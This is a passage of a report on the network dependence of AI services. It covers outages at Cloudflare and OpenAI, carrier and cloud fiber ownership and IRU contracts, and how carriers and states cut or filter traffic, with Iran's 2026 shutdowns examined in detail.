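An agent on a longer task makes many such calls, and it usually sends the whole history of the task with each request to the model. The personal assistant in the 3GPP tests uploaded about 176 kilobytes per task, whereas a typed question rarely exceeds a few kilobytes. It downloaded about 354 kilobytes, roughly as much as a streamed chat answer of 800 tokens. On the congested line, the average time per task rose from 11.4 seconds to 26.6, a much larger slowdown than for text chat, but the assistant still completed all 200 tasks.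 It contacted 28 different destinations over the whole test, and a carrier that blocked one of them could disrupt a task without blocking the model.

Delay matters less for agents that work alone for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues gave a coding agent one instruction, which led to 24 exchanges with the model over 15 minutes. A satellite connection that added 0.7 seconds to each exchange would lengthen the job by about 17 seconds, or 2 percent. An outage of several minutes could stop the job altogether.

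### What a request needs besides the model

A user's question can reach the model only if the user's access network is working, a DNS server supplies the right address, and the user's device sets up an encrypted connection. Any of these can fail even when the AI company's chips and links are working.

Access network failures are local. Traffic from the British provider TalkTalk fell by about half for a little over an hour on March 25, 2026 (Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). TalkTalk's customers could still reach a chatbot by switching to a phone on another company's network.

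A DNS failure can spread much further. On May 5, 2026, the registry for German addresses published faulty digital signatures, which DNS servers use to check that an address is genuine. Millions of .de names became unreachable, according to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's own DNS service reduced the effect by returning older answers it had saved.

To set up encryption, the server must present a certificate, a file in which a trusted organization confirms that the server belongs to the domain the user requested. Without a valid certificate, browsers refuse the connection or warn the user. The server keeps its own copy, so an outage at the issuing organization does little harm until the certificate needs renewing. But if the certificate expires, the service's users everywhere can lose access at once.

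### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's content delivery network serves about 20 percent of the world's websites. When it failed on November 18, 2025, several AI services became unreachable, the clearest example so far of an outside company's fault having that effect.

Prince attributes the failure to a change of database permissions, which made the database return duplicate entries for a file that Cloudflare uses to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. The file normally lists about 60 characteristics, and the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the software could handle. Cloudflare's systems produced a new version every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network, where the oversized versions crashed the software that forwards traffic. For a while, good and bad versions alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers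 at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, by installing an older file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that users were getting error messages from Cloudflare's servers during the outage. This means their requests had arrived but the servers could not process them, so every cable and carrier involved could have been working normally.

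Besides ChatGPT and Claude, the outage affected OpenAI's video service Sora, the shopping platform Shopify and the website of New Jersey's public transport system, according to SiliconANGLE. But people could still use OpenAI's models outside the browser. OpenAI (2025) reports errors on its websites for a little over three hours, while the ChatGPT and Sora phone apps and the API kept working.

### Similar cases in 2026

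On February 20, 2026, a change in Cloudflare's address management mistakenly withdrew the BGP routes of some customers who use their own internet addresses with the company (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Other networks no longer had routes to those addresses, and some of the customers' services became unreachable. The mistake resembled the way states disconnect networks on purpose.

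On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to be down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, cited an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing center, which also affected companies that use its chips. Some of SpaceXAI's services were down for about three and a half hours.

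The outages may have had a shared cause, since AI companies rent computing capacity from one another and from the same cloud providers, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that none of the companies had identified one. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions another theory, popular on social media, that people who lost Grok and Claude switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation does not mention such a surge. Nothing the three companies published suggests that an outside carrier was the cause.

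### What serving from many regions protects against

A company can depend less on any one link by running copies of a model in several regions, which is much easier than splitting a training run. Each region needs its own copy of the parameters. One trillion parameters fit in 2 terabytes, which a 100 Gbps link can carry in under three minutes. Servers there can then answer questions without exchanging anything with the site that trained the model.

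If a cable cut or a power failure isolates one region, the company can direct users to another. A path 5,000 kilometers longer adds about 50 milliseconds to the round trip, which a chat user would not notice. Using several regions also protects against physical destruction. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the United Arab Emirates and took its Bahrain region offline. Millward reports that AWS encouraged customers to back up their data or move their work to regions outside the Middle East.

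The remaining regions need enough spare chips, however. If n equal regions share the work and one fails, the load on each of the others becomes:

new load = old load × n ÷ (n − 1)

If three regions are each running at 80 percent of capacity and one is lost, the other two would have to run at 120 percent, so some requests would fail. The network could easily carry the redirected text, but the chips could not process it all. OpenAI accidentally caused a similar problem on July 14, 2026, when ChatGPT's website had errors for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) attributes the errors to a configuration change that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

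Extra regions also help little when they all rely on the same component. Cloudflare has machines all over the world, and the faulty file reached every one of them. A service can fail because of its databases, too. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) describes a power failure at one of a cloud provider's data centers on December 26, 2024. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but the provider's staff had to switch to another region by hand. More than 90 percent of requests to ChatGPT and several other products failed during the incident, and ChatGPT took nearly eight hours to recover fully.

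### Who loses what when an international link is cut

People on the public internet depend on the remaining routes out of the country. If some cables remain, BGP can direct traffic over them, and text chat needs so little bandwidth that it may work almost as before. Video and voice will suffer first if those cables are crowded. If no route remains, users cannot reach any model abroad. A model in a data center inside the country might still be usable, but only if users can log in and look up its address without relying on systems abroad. OpenAI's database trouble in 2024 suggests that a company cannot assume they can.

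Some businesses rent a private link from a carrier to connect directly to a cloud provider. Their requests can bypass the public internet and the content delivery networks in front of consumer websites, so an outage like Cloudflare's may not affect them. If the private link runs through the severed cable, the business loses its connection unless it has paid for a second route. A link to a data center in the same country keeps working, if the model runs there. One disadvantage of private links is that the carrier knows which customer uses each circuit and can disconnect that customer without affecting others.

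People who run a model on their own computer depend least on the network. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. Nguyen and colleagues ran one of these, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from Alibaba, on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. They used a compressed version with 4 bits per parameter, about 61 gigabytes in size. It would take roughly 80 minutes to download at 100 Mbps, or someone could carry it across a border on a portable drive.

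After that, the model can answer questions without a connection. Its owner still cannot search the web, use online tools or download a newer version during an outage, so a local model is a better substitute for a chatbot than for an agent. One desktop machine also serves only a few people at a time. To serve a whole population, a country would need its own data centers and would have to acquire the chips before the link was cut.

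## Who owns and operates the links that AI companies use?

The largest cloud companies run their own long-distance networks and own all or part of dozens of submarine cables, but on land they still get much of their fiber from carriers. AI companies without their own networks depend on carriers, cloud companies or both. A carrier's control over a customer depends largely on what it has sold that customer.

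### From rented capacity to an owned cable

Lit capacity gives the customer the least control because the carrier runs all the equipment. Its main attraction is that the customer can start sending data on the first day, according to HGM Legal's *An “indefeasible right of use” in capacity*.

A leased wavelength gives the customer somewhat more. One strand of fiber can carry dozens of colors of light at once, each a separate signal, and the customer has sole use of one, so other customers' traffic can't crowd it. But the carrier still runs the amplifiers and usually the lasers, so it can switch the signal off from its control room. Slowing the connection is harder because a wavelength runs at a fixed rate. The carrier would have to substitute a slower one or, if the customer leases several, withdraw some of them.

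When a company uses a carrier's dark fiber, the carrier can no longer shut off the link remotely. A company that lays its own cable also chooses the route and decides who else may use the cable.

| Form of control | Who can switch it off | Who can watch the traffic | Who repairs the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit capacity | The carrier, remotely | The carrier, through its own machines | The carrier |
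| Leased wavelength | The carrier, remotely | The carrier, by copying the signal | The carrier |
| Dark fiber | The customer remotely, the carrier by hand | The customer, or anyone who taps the glass | Usually the carrier, for a fee |
| Own cable | The owner | The owner, or anyone who taps the glass | The owner or its contractor |

### What an indefeasible right of use protects

AT&T pioneered the indefeasible right of use (IRU) in the 1960s to give other companies access to undersea cables. *Dark Fiber Transactions* (Lide, 2016) explains that the buyer typically gets exclusive use of the fiber for about 20 years, its expected useful life, and pays almost the whole price at the start. The seller keeps legal title but has few grounds for taking the fiber back, because the buyer has met its main obligation by paying. An ordinary dark fiber lease is weaker because it runs for up to five years,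 often with options to renew, according to the National Law Review. If the lease has no such option, a carrier that wants a higher price or a different customer can wait for it to end.

US courts have seldom ruled on what an indefeasible right of use (IRU) is. In 2006 a bankruptcy court considered an IRU in fibers that the telephone company WorldCom had acquired from a smaller carrier. WorldCom had paid in advance and could buy the title for ten dollars after 20 years. The court held that WorldCom had a property right, not merely a contractual one, and that this right survived the bankruptcy proceeding. A cloud company with a similar agreement could argue that its fibers would remain available to it if the carrier failed, although Lide notes that the court limited its ruling to WorldCom's agreement.

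The court relied partly on the fact that the agreement identified particular strands. Carriers also sell IRUs that do not specify strands. Telstra International's *Service Schedule* (2025) offers an IRU as lit capacity, as part of a fiber's spectrum or as a whole fiber pair. By the court's reasoning, a buyer of lit capacity may have little more than a service contract. HGM Legal also questions whether an IRU of this kind gives the buyer as much as its name suggests.

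A seller can also restrict how the customer uses the fiber. Lide gives the example of a telephone company that leases out spare strands but forbids the customer to compete with it. A cloud company's legal protection therefore depends on the terms of each contract, and the large AI contracts are not public.

### How much the cloud companies have built

In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft says its new AI network added more than 120,000 "new fiber miles" across the United States in one year. In its article on the Atlanta site, Microsoft says that only some of the cables are newly built and that it repurposed others it had acquired years before. It does not say how many miles are in each group. The addition increased Microsoft's total mileage by more than 25 percent, and the company now lists over 800,000 kilometers (about 500,000 miles) of network fiber worldwide.

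These totals are easy to misread, because the industry measures networks in two different units:

fiber miles = route miles × number of strands in the cable

A route mile is a mile of ground with a cable in it. One mile of cable with 1,000 strands counts as one route mile but 1,000 fiber miles. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles apart. If all of Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles ran in a straight line between them, they would make about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, which could carry about 4.4 Pbps with Meta's equipment. The real network covers more routes, so most of its links probably have fewer strands.

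By Google's own count, its backbone is larger than Microsoft's. Koley and Singh report that it has more than 10 million kilometers of fiber on land and under the sea, connects 43 cloud regions and carried ten times as much traffic in 2025 as in 2020. That length is about twelve times Microsoft's total, but the two companies may count differently. Neither total separates owned fiber from leased fiber. In an older post, Microsoft says it uses dark fiber on city, land and submarine routes.

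The cloud companies' ownership is clearest in submarine cables. Until the last decade, groups of telephone companies owned most submarine cable capacity and leased it to others, according to Staple's *The coming fight over big tech’s subsea cables*. The research firm TeleGeography lists the cables in which "content providers", its term for companies such as Google and Meta, have invested. The list grew from 20 cables in 2017 to more than 60 in June 2024, according to Mauldin (2024), *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*. The August 2026 version has entries for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Content providers also hold fiber pairs, leases and indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) on other cables.

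Google announced three new cables in the Americas in August 2026, Alisios, Canoa and OlaLuz (Mitchell, 2026, *Google unveils three new subsea cables across the Americas*). Meta plans a cable called Petal between the United States and France, which would be the first transoceanic cable with petabit capacity (DCD, *Meta plans Petal, the first transoceanic subsea cable at petabit capacity*). Obosyan points to Google's cable between South Africa and Australia, a route that a traditional carrier would have had little reason to build but that makes sense for Google as a link between its own facilities.

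Content providers accounted for 75 percent of the international capacity in use in 2025, according to TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution*. TeleGeography expects their use to grow ninefold by 2035, or about 25 percent a year. The 75 percent figure measures who uses the capacity, not who owns the cables, and TeleGeography cannot separate AI from other traffic. The figure also excludes domestic links, such as those used for a training run between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

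### What they still buy from carriers

Carriers have sold the most to AI companies on land routes inside the United States. Lumen, one of the country's largest fiber owners, sells private networks under the name Private Connectivity Fabric. The company reported $8.5 billion in sales during 2024 to customers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Lumen Technologies' *Schedule 14A*, a filing to shareholders. By November 2026 the total had passed $13.5 billion, according to *Lumen Technologies Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026). Lumen's chief executive, Kate Johnson, said large cloud companies use these networks to train AI models.

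Under some of the contracts, customers pay for new cable. Lumen planned to install 5 million fiber miles for them in 2026 and passed that target more than two months early. Under other contracts, customers lease empty ducts, the plastic pipes through which installers pull cable. A company that puts its own cable in Lumen's duct owns the cable but still needs Lumen's permission and cooperation to reach it, so this arrangement falls between dark fiber and a fully private route.

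Verizon has made similar deals. In November 2025 it agreed to build new long-distance routes between Amazon's data centers, according to Reuters' *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network* (2025). In July 2026 it announced that Google would use Verizon's dark fiber to connect data centers, in a deal that Verizon's chief executive valued at "well in excess of a billion dollars", according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026). TechRadar's *Verizon scores $1 billion Google deal to connect its data centers* (2026) reports that the fiber was already in the ground. Google is renting this fiber in addition to the 10 million kilometers of network it already has.

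Zayo, the carrier behind WhiteFiber's two-site cluster, has the most ambitious published building plan. Tomás (2026), in *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*, reports that Zayo plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including more than 8,000 miles of long-haul fiber with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The 15,000 miles include "overbuilds", which add cable along routes that Zayo already has. In April 2026, Zayo divided the 8,000 miles into about 3,000 miles on six new routes and more than 5,000 miles of overbuilds.

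An overbuild adds capacity but gives customers much less protection than a new route does. If the old and new cables follow the same road or railway, one landslide can break both, and one landowner or local authority may be able to obstruct both. The first of the routes should open in 2027 and the last by 2030.

The 8,000 route miles will contain more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of nearly 1,900 strands per cable route. At that density, Microsoft's entire 120,000-mile addition would fit in 64 miles of Zayo's network. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, will also lease long-distance fiber on eight existing Zayo routes, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*. The lease is partly for NVIDIA's own use and partly, Zayo executives said, so that other companies in the industry can get capacity. Zayo will own and operate every route.

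In South Korea, the carrier KT sells a finished service rather than unlit fiber. In October 2026 it began offering AI data centers dedicated lines at 400 and 800 Gbps, up from a previous maximum of about 100 Gbps. KT designs the routes itself over 840,000 kilometers of fiber and can provide two separate paths between sites. It has not published prices, latency guarantees or how traffic would move to the second path after a failure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*.

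One 800 Gbps line would take 20 seconds to carry the 2 terabytes of gradients from a trillion-parameter model, which is far too long to repeat at every synchronous step. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, the same line could carry one of 24 compressed fragments in about 0.2 seconds. A Korean company that trained this way could use a single line, but it would depend on equipment that KT runs.

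### What a carrier keeps when it sells dark fiber

A customer that lights its own strands still depends on other people's property. The cable usually lies in the carrier's duct, often alongside strands that other customers use. The duct crosses land under rights of way, which are permissions from landowners, railways and public authorities. In a contract between the carriers Qwest and Frontier, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of USE OF QWEST SYSTEM Clause in Contracts*, Frontier accepts that its fibers depend on Qwest's underlying rights, and Qwest declares that it has not breached those rights in a way that would let a landowner end them early. A cloud company with a 20-year right to use fibers can therefore still lose the route if a right of way ends.

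Long routes also need amplifiers about every 80 to 100 kilometers. The distance between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would require about a dozen amplifier sites. The customer may own the amplifiers, but they often sit in the carrier's huts, where the carrier controls power and access. A submarine cable comes ashore at a landing station, which may belong to a local carrier even if a cloud company owns the cable. From there the data needs a land route. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* finds that cloud companies are taking part in more than two-thirds of planned submarine cables, but that carriers remain critical on land and in the last stretch to users.

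Repairs give the carrier its most practical power. An IRU customer usually pays an annual charge that covers routine maintenance and emergency repairs to cut cables, so it relies on the carrier's crews. When a cable with 1,728 strands breaks, a crew has to rejoin the strands one group at a time, and someone has to decide whose come first. Some contracts limit the damage if the carrier fails to act. Under a clause in Law Insider's *IRU Fiber definition*, the customer may be given permission to repair the network itself and claim the cost as damages. At sea, repairs can also require a state's permission.

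### AI developers that rent their chips

A developer that rents computing power usually has no contract with the carrier. Microsoft's AI sites do work for OpenAI, for example, but Microsoft operates the network between the sites. If a carrier cut one of those links, OpenAI would have to rely on Microsoft to find another path. Microsoft itself could also limit the traffic.

This dependence has advantages. A cloud company that buys from several carriers and owns some of its routes can protect a tenant better than most developers could protect themselves, and the tenant doesn't have to negotiate with any of the carriers. Amazon, for example, buys from Lumen, Zayo and AT&T as well as Verizon to keep its network redundant, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways*.

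Neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI chips, generally offer less protection. Many grew out of cryptocurrency mining businesses with sites far from population centers (Bryan, 2026, *The AI Revolution and the Physical Internet*). These sites have power but may have little fiber. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes the same problem at newer data centers. Neoclouds have begun buying private fiber from Lumen. A developer that rents from a neocloud may depend on both the neocloud and a single carrier that serves it.

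Renting from two cloud companies reduces this risk for inference but helps less with synchronous training, which would need a very high-capacity link between the two companies' networks. Google sells such connections in increments of 3.2 Tbps, but a training run that used one would stop if either company withdrew it.

### In China, carriers also run AI clusters

China's three main carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are state-owned and have gone much further into computing than Lumen or Zayo. They run the national backbones and international gateways, sell cloud services and build clusters of AI chips. In 2024 China Mobile opened an AI computing center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with about 20,000 accelerators, and China Telecom said it had trained a language model with more than 100 billion parameters on Chinese-made chips. The carriers owned both these clusters and the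 fiber leading to them, though the clusters were small compared with today's largest American sites.

The Chinese government's "East Data, West Computing" scheme, launched in 2022, designates eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Several are in western and northern regions with plentiful land and energy, and the carriers supply the long-distance links to eastern cities. The scheme covers ordinary data processing as well as AI.

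Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have their own large data centers, but they cannot copy Google's or Meta's approach to fiber because Chinese rules reserve basic telecommunications networks for majority state-owned companies. They have to get long-distance links from the state carriers, which also compete with them in cloud computing.

An American carrier that tried to disrupt a training run would usually be acting against a customer that has its own equipment, other suppliers and an enforceable contract. A Chinese state carrier may own the chips, the link between sites and the network connection to users. The Chinese government can give orders directly to the operator of the cluster, so controlling the link adds less to its power over state-owned AI than to its power over private companies that depend on the same network.

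### Are carriers gaining or losing leverage?

Much of the evidence suggests that carriers have lost leverage over the biggest cloud companies. These customers own cables, run their own equipment, buy from competing carriers and pay for land routes under contracts that are probably hard to revoke. Lumen's finances also suggest that it cannot dictate terms. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Lumen's revenue fell 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $2.72 billion, and that it lost $265 million, despite its $13.5 billion in private fiber deals. The revenue decline partly reflects the sale of its home fiber business and the shrinking of older services, so by itself it is weak evidence about fiber prices.

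When these deals totaled just over $10 billion, Lumen expected them to generate recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million by the end of 2028, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*. If that is an annual amount, it equals about 4 percent of Lumen's current revenue. Most of the money seems to come from one-time payments, after which the carrier has little left to charge for. However, a customer that has paid in advance can no longer withhold the purchase price if the carrier is slow to make a repair, and may have to go to court.

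Carriers may be gaining leverage because long-distance routes are scarce. Johnson said the cloud companies are pressing Lumen to deliver faster. A new long-distance route needs permits from hundreds of municipalities, so a customer in a hurry cannot simply build its own to avoid using an existing carrier. Bill Long, Zayo's strategy chief, said his company was "kind of the only one" to have built new US routes at scale in the past seven or eight years. The number of owners is also falling. Verizon bought Frontier for $20 billion, and Zayo's purchase of Crown Castle's fiber business added 90,000 route miles in cities, according to Zayo.

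Some carriers still have spare fiber. Lumen reported that customers were using 57 percent of its network and that it planned to raise the share to 70 percent by 2028. Zayo had enough spare capacity on the eight existing routes where NVIDIA is leasing fiber that it did not have to add cable. Bryan notes that some buyers are ordering more than they currently need as insurance against uncertain demand. If that demand falls short, carriers could be left with unused fiber around 2030.

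The carriers also disagree about how profitable scarcity is. Lumen's finance chief, Chris Stansbury, said that the economics of building a new route "stink" and that Lumen had walked away from several deals. Long called Zayo's deal with NVIDIA "good business with an attractive return profile". Both were defending their own company's strategy. Lumen is still building a new route, from Seattle to Minneapolis, because a partner is sharing the cost. If carriers could charge whatever they wanted for scarce routes, Lumen would have had less reason to turn customers away.

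Scarcity seems to have improved the carriers' bargaining position before a contract is signed, when they can influence the price, route and delivery date. It has given them much less power to interrupt a large customer's service afterwards. A carrier that cut off Google or Microsoft would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future contracts, and the customer might have other routes. A neocloud that rents lit capacity at a remote site with one fiber route has none of these protections, and neither do the developers that rent its chips.

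## How do carriers and states cut or slow traffic, and what happened when they did?

Carriers that cut off customers for commercial or political reasons have usually had little effect, because the customers could buy capacity from someone else. States that control every route across their borders have had far more effect. In 2026 Iran kept most of its 90 million people off the global internet for months while letting approved users through. Such cuts can block access to AI services, but no carrier or state is publicly known to have deliberately cut the links between an AI cluster's own sites.

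### The methods

Switching off a circuit usually affects only one customer. The carrier can restore lit capacity in minutes, but it must send a technician to restore dark fiber. This method works equally well on links between data centers and links to users.

Ending a peering or transit contract closes one path between two networks. Contracts usually require notice, but a company willing to risk a lawsuit can disconnect immediately. BGP then moves the traffic to other paths, and users may not notice unless those paths are congested.

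When a network withdraws its BGP routes, other networks lose access to its addresses within minutes. This cuts off every service at those addresses, including any that the government wants to keep. Withdrawing routes would not stop a training run whose sites exchange gradients over private links, which don't depend on public routes.

Removing a domain name leaves the servers connected but makes them hard to find. The organization that registers the name can suspend it, or the operator of a DNS server can withhold the address. DNS servers keep copies of earlier answers for minutes or hours, so a name disappears and comes back gradually.

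Filtering with DPI is more selective. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes Iran's system. When a user looks up a banned site, the filter replies with a false address that leads to a block page. If the user gets the right address some other way, the filter reads the site's name in the first message of the encrypted connection and injects a false signal that ends the connection. It also restricts UDP, a way of sending packets without waiting for confirmation. Voice calls often use UDP, as do many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's destination by sending traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another server.

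The same equipment can throttle traffic by delaying or discarding some packets, which makes the sender's software send more slowly. A carrier that sells lit capacity can also throttle a private link by lowering the circuit's rate.

A whitelist blocks new VPNs that an ordinary filter would miss, but someone has to decide in advance which users and services the country needs. A whitelist is much easier to sustain where domestic services can replace foreign ones.

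| Method | Who can do it | How fast | How precise | How reversible | What it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a circuit | The carrier, or anyone with access to the equipment | Minutes, longer on dark fiber | One link | In minutes, if nothing is damaged | Both training links and user access |
| Ending peering or transit | Either party to the contract | At once or after a notice period | All traffic on one path between two networks | Needs a new agreement | Mainly user access |
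| Withdrawing BGP routes | The network that announces them, sometimes on a state's orders | Minutes | Whole blocks of addresses | Minutes to hours | Mainly user access |
| Removing a domain name | Registries, registrars and DNS operators | Minutes to days | One name | Minutes to days | User access |
| Filtering with DPI | Access networks and national gateways | Almost at once, after installation | One site, app or protocol, with mistakes | Almost at once | User access |
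| Throttling | Access networks, gateways and sellers of lit capacity | Almost at once | From one app to a whole link | Almost at once | Both |
| Whitelisting | Access networks and national gateways | Quickly, but preparation can take years | Chosen users and services | Quickly | User access, including data centers' connections abroad |

### Cogent and Lumen leave Russia

The best-known case of carriers cutting off customers on their own initiative followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Cogent, an American transit provider, told its Russian customers that it would end their service on March 4, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Four days later, Lumen announced that it was leaving Russia too and said it feared action by the Russian state against its network. Both companies sold transit to large Russian carriers. The London Internet Exchange also suspended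 two of these carriers, Rostelecom and MegaFon, that month.

Russia stayed online because its carriers already bought transit from several other foreign companies, and BGP moved traffic onto those connections. The largest Russian carriers also had their own links to cities such as Frankfurt and Stockholm, where many networks sell capacity. Popular domestic services such as Yandex and VK did not need the international links. Russians lost far more access when their own government blocked Facebook and Instagram in the same month.

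Cogent and Lumen could have isolated Russia only if every other carrier linking the country to the rest of the world had also cut service, including Russia's own. Similarly, an AI company that lost one transit supplier could serve its users through another, but public transit would be a poor substitute for a private link between two training sites.

### Iran's January blackout

Almost all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), so Iran could do what Cogent and Lumen could not. A second gateway mainly serves universities. Aceto and colleagues report that the government also controls all the major telecom operators in some way. Over more than a decade, the government had built the National Information Network, a domestic network that can keep banking, messaging and other services running without a connection abroad.

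Iran's government had used less complete methods before. In 2019 it withdrew some BGP routes, and in 2022 it shut down mobile networks at night. During the war with Israel in June 2025, it filtered traffic at the gateway, which cut international traffic by about 90 percent while leaving the routes in place.

Protests over the economy began in Iran on December 28, 2025, and users in several cities soon found that their apps did not load even though their phones were connected. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that the share of web requests using HTTP/3, a newer web protocol that runs over UDP, fell from as much as 40 percent to 5 percent on the mobile network Irancell on December 31.

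The nationwide cut came on January 8. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, reconstructs it from traffic data collected by the network-monitoring company Kentik:

1. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. IPv6 carried less than 1 percent of Iran's incoming traffic, so few people would have noticed.
2. At 16:30, traffic over the older system, IPv4, began to fall. It had almost stopped by 18:45.
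3. At 19:00, TIC disconnected from some of its transit providers, including Rostelecom, and from every network with which it peered for free.

About 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 address space nevertheless remained in the world's routing tables. Other networks could still direct traffic to Iran, but equipment at the edge of Iran's network blocked it. Madory argues that keeping these routes made it possible for the authorities to whitelist individual users, reconnecting them while everyone else stayed offline. If TIC had withdrawn the IPv4 routes as well, the whole country would have become unreachable, as Egypt did in 2011.

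Filterwatch, a project that monitors internet censorship in Iran, reports that the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to carry out the shutdown. At first the authorities also cut text messages, landlines and the National Information Network, Iran's domestic network. The domestic network cut is the most directly relevant to training, because a state that does this could also interrupt traffic between data centers inside the country.

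The authorities could not keep all services off for long. Filterwatch cites an estimate that the shutdown cost 5 trillion tomans (50 trillion rials) a day. Domestic services began to return in mid-January, followed by a few foreign ones. Google Search worked again on some mobile networks by January 17, but most of the global internet remained blocked. From January 27, many more networks could exchange traffic with the outside world, but estimates of that traffic over the next few weeks range from 25 to 59 percent of the earlier level.

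### The cut from February 28

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and within hours the Iranian government cut the country off from the internet again. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic begin to collapse at about 07:00 UTC and fall to well under 1 percent of its previous level. The monitoring group NetBlocks first measured connectivity at about 4 percent of normal. Connectivity then stayed at roughly 1 percent of the pre-war level, according to SBS (2026). The government said it needed the shutdown to defend against cyberattacks and deny its enemies intelligence.

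Whitelisting had advanced considerably since January. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, found that traffic during a ten-day span well into the second shutdown was orders of magnitude larger than in the first ten days of the January shutdown. The traffic grew as the government authorized more people and companies. IPinfo (2026) found that many consumer providers had lost more than 95 percent of their measurable presence on the internet, while TIC, some universities and certain commercial cloud providers held steady or grew.

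The government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said openly in March that access went to those "who can better deliver the message". ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) followed 97 verified accounts based in Iran on the social network X. In the January blackout, 64 of them kept posting and produced 1,368 posts in ten days. Between February 28 and April 23, 90 accounts published 40,591 posts. The accounts belonged to state media, politicians, commentators and less prominent supporters of the government. ASL19 chose accounts known to stay online during shutdowns, so its figures can't be used to estimate how many Iranians had access overall.

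In Iran, officials and other trusted people used "white SIM cards", which bypassed the national filter. Businesses and some professionals could apply for a paid service called Internet Pro. Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) reports that applicants submitted a business license or similar document, and the operator matched their national identity number to the owner of the SIM card. Approved users typically received a fixed internet address, which made their traffic easy to trace. In early April, three subscribers could use WhatsApp but still could not use Telegram. DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026) reports that the service also limited daily use of foreign websites.

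Other people bought access on the black market. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran for *The price of access*. A gigabyte through a workaround that worked cost about 100,000 rials before the war, and the price rose to between 4 and 7 million. Terminals for Starlink, a satellite service that connects users without passing through TIC, sold for as much as $2,000, compared with about $550 in neighboring countries. Filterwatch credits Starlink with connecting thousands of people during the January blackout, but that is a tiny fraction of the population. The authorities jammed Starlink's signal in some cities. Madory, in *Internet and Airstrikes*, also describes a crackdown on Iranians who shared whitelisted connections.

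### What the shutdown cost

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated the shutdown's direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). At that rate, direct losses over 88 days would total $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion.

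The Iranian newspaper *Shargh* published a higher figure. Iran International's *Iran’s internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026) reports it as more than 3,000 trillion rials over 60 days, or roughly $4 billion. That is about $67 million a day. The exchange rate may explain the gap. The same article equates 20 million rials with about $12, and at that rate the total is only $1.8 billion, or $30 million a day. *Shargh*'s figure also equals 5 trillion tomans a day, the same as the January estimate, so the two may not be independent.

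About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet, according to the communications minister. Internet Pro let the government relieve some of the economic pressure without reconnecting the public. By Madory's reasoning, such exceptions make a long shutdown easier to sustain.

### A partial return

Reconnecting the country required a political decision. President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy in May, and on May 25 it voted 9 to 2 to restore access. Traffic began to rise the next day, 88 days into the cut by Filterwatch's count. An administrative court then suspended the committee's authority, but the reconnection continued.

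Early on, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86 percent of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40 percent. The figures differed because NetBlocks measured whether devices could connect and Kentik measured how much data they moved. According to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), the authorities had reopened the gateways but restricted the bandwidth behind them, so traffic per device fell to the lowest level on record. Filterwatch also describes artificial delays, severe limits on UDP, unstable connections and DNS tampering.

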